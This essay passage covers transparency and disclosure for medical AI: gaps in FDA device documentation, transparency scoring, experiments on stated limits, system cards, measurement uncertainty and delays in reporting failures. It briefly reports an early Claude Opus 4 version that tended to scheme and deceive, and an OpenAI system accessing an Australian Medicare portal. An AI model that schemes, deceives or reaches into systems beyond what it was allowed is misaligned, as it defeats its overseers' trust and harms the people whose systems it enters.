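*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined documents on the FDA's website for all 903 AI devices on the agency's list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For another 218, they stated that the company had done no such study, and for the remaining 180, they did not indicate whether there had been one.

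Many of the 505 reported studies came with little detail:

| Information | Devices reporting it | Share of the 505 with a study | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 246 | 49% | 27% |
| Share of real cases found (sensitivity) | 183 | 36% | 20% |
| Results or data by sex | 145 | 29% | 16% |
| Results or data by age | 117 | 23% | 13% |
| AUC | 82 | 16% | 9% |

For about one device in five, a hospital could learn from these documents how often the device misses the condition it looks for. Only 12 of the studies were identified as randomised trials.

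Most of these gaps do not mean that a company broke the rules. About 97% of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not always require clinical testing. A company may also have published a journal study that the FDA's documents do not mention. Even so, missing information may be a warning sign. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which companies more often recalled devices that had no reported validation. Their own estimate also suggests a higher risk for devices with missing study information, although it is compatible with no extra risk.

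The study of 691 devices found similar gaps. Only 31 devices (4.5%) had information on the demographics of the people in their studies, and 60 (8.7%) had an assessment of bias. The documents named the study sites for fewer than a fifth of the devices, and the median for those devices was four sites.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 medical AI products on how much information was available about their purpose, development, ethics, testing and use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Information was available for all 14 on what data they take in and what they produce, which a customer needs to know to operate them. The source of the training data was disclosed for only five, and the equipment that had produced the data was named for two. The four products with no scientific publications scored lowest.

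Asking for the information directly may help, but gaps remain. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* used a questionnaire on much the same topics for three medical AI tools, and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Two tools scored 67% and the third 59%. Business constraints were one obstacle to disclosure. The tools also relied partly on outside datasets with limited documentation, so some facts were unavailable even to someone willing to disclose them.

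Academic studies of AI for eye disease also vary in how completely they report their work. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found that the studies reported between 39% and 87% of the items assessed, and that most poorly defined the appropriate scope of use.

These scores measure whether a supplier has answered a question, not whether the answer is true or reassuring. A supplier that reports poor results for older patients gets the same credit as one that reports excellent results. A buyer could use a low score to decide which questions to ask, but a high score does not justify skipping a local test.

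### Whether stated limits change how people use AI

Even a complete and accurate card helps patients only if someone acts on it. Researchers have mostly tested explanations or expressions of doubt shown beside each answer, and have much less often tested cards that users read beforehand.

In one of the larger experiments with clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked what was causing it. Some participants saw predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some of this group also saw an image highlighting the areas of the x-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed that it was relying on the wrong ones.

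Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the images were added, the drop was 9.1 points, but the difference could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Clinicians had to work out from the images that the model was unreliable. A plain statement that it overdiagnosed pneumonia in older patients might have worked better, but this experiment did not test one.

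Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public, so clinicians might respond differently, particularly after seeing the same phrase hundreds of times.

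A warning is most useful when it shows the reader where to look. Suppose an AI scribe writes 100 notes, ten of which contain a serious error, and marks 15 notes as uncertain, including seven of those ten. A doctor with time to check 15 notes against the recordings would find seven errors by checking the marked ones. If every note instead carried the warning "may contain mistakes", she would have to choose 15 at random and would find 1.5 errors on average. Marking specific notes also has a drawback, because she may read the unmarked notes less carefully, and three of them contain errors.

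Hospitals can also be slow to act on evidence that a tool they bought performs poorly. Many kept the old version of Epic's sepsis alert for years after researchers had reported its poor performance. Replacing software takes money and staff time, and some hospitals may have had good local results. But the delay suggests that publishing a weak tool's limitations is not enough to end its use.

### System cards for general models

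A model such as the one behind a chatbot has thousands of uses, so its developer cannot describe every population and setting. Developers instead publish system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages and typically cover how often the model makes things up, whether it helps with dangerous requests, how it behaves when it acts on its own, and what safeguards the company has added. A hospital can learn from a system card that the underlying model sometimes invents facts, but not how often an AI scribe built on that model leaves out an allergy, because that also depends on the microphone, the clinic and the supplier's instructions to the model.

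The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and usually runs them. Outside groups sometimes contribute findings, including critical ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included advice from Apollo Research against releasing an early version of the model because it tended to scheme and deceive. Anthropic released a later version. Readers could see the criticism and the company's response, but could not independently check whether the problem remained.

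Companies have also skipped or delayed their cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California has since passed SB 53, which requires the developers it covers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk. It does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests, so a card can comply even if its tests were poor.

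Evaluators can disclose weaknesses in their own measurements, though this is rarer than disclosing weaknesses in the model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described none of them as robust.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. Suppose a test contains only five tasks that take a person more than two days, and a model completes three. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time could be well below two days or far above. Small scoring choices could also change the estimate a lot. Many readers would have taken a single figure as settled. Given three values and a warning instead, a company or regulator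 that needs a limit on what the model can do knows it has to look for other evidence.

### Telling people after a failure

A model card can list only known failures. When a system fails in a new way, the people affected need to hear about it soon enough to protect themselves, usually before the investigation is finished.

The Australian Medicare case shows how long disclosure can take. In June 2026, an OpenAI system accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and in October it conceded that its response had been "not good enough".

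| Period | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access in June to 10 September | 72 to 101 days | Both of the measures below |
| From OpenAI's knowledge in August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days | A fixed deadline for telling those affected |
| From the access to OpenAI's knowledge | The remainder, at least a month | Better monitoring of what the system does |

These are ranges because exact days are not available for the first two events. A developer is responsible for watching its own systems, but OpenAI can at least say that it did not know during the weeks before August, which it cannot say about the weeks after. Even if it was still establishing what had happened, it could have told the government that the portal had been involved and that more information would follow. The government could then have checked its own records while they were fresh. England's duty of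 candour similarly requires hospitals to speak to patients before they know the cause. For comparison, California and the EU give companies 15 days to report many of the incidents their laws cover, so a company that learned of such an incident before 26 August would have missed the deadline by 10 September.

The delay also kept anyone outside OpenAI from deciding how to respond. If the company had shared the information, a government that runs a similar portal elsewhere might have looked for the same kind of access in August.

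Public bodies that buy AI can also fail to disclose its problems. US Medicare is running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce these demands. The records became public in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for them, according to Nonalgorithmic.

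The same account reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI may have been too strict, or it may have been designed to pass uncertain requests to a person. Suppliers in the pilot earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, so patients and doctors have good reason to want to know which it was.

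### Whether disclosure shifts the blame to users

One objection to disclosing limitations is that a stated limit can work as a disclaimer. Suppose a supplier's card says that its AI scribe may leave out drug allergies and that clinicians must check every note. A patient then receives penicillin because the scribe left their allergy out of the note. The supplier can point to the card and the hospital can point to the doctor who signed the note, so the supplier pays nothing even though it built the scribe and could have changed it.

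This objection is serious when users cannot realistically do what the card asks. In the simulations Ratwani described, three-quarters of physicians missed an error in an AI-written draft. A supplier that knows this and still relies on "clinicians must check every note" has shifted responsibility to clinicians without reducing the risk. It could, for example, have made the scribe compare each note with the patient's allergy list and alert the doctor when the two differ.

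The usual reply is that hospitals carry much of the responsibility anyway, and without disclosure they have less information to act on. Legal 500 reports that hospitals and clinicians made this argument against HTI-5, objecting that removing standard disclosures would shift the work of vetting AI onto them. A hospital that is told the scribe has never been tested with interpreters can keep it out of interpreted visits. If the hospital ignores that disclosure and a patient is harmed, it seems fair to hold the hospital at least partly responsible.

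Disclosure can also make a supplier easier to hold to account, because others can check its written claims. If a supplier states on a card that the scribe captures 99% of allergies and an audit finds 90%, the hospital has a specific promise to enforce.

A contract could divide the responsibility along these lines. The supplier would pay for failures it knew about and left off the card, and the hospital would pay for uses the card lists as ones to avoid. But a supplier that pays only for failures it knows about has a reason not to look for more, so the contract would also need to state which tests the supplier must run, how many cases each must include, and when to repeat them.
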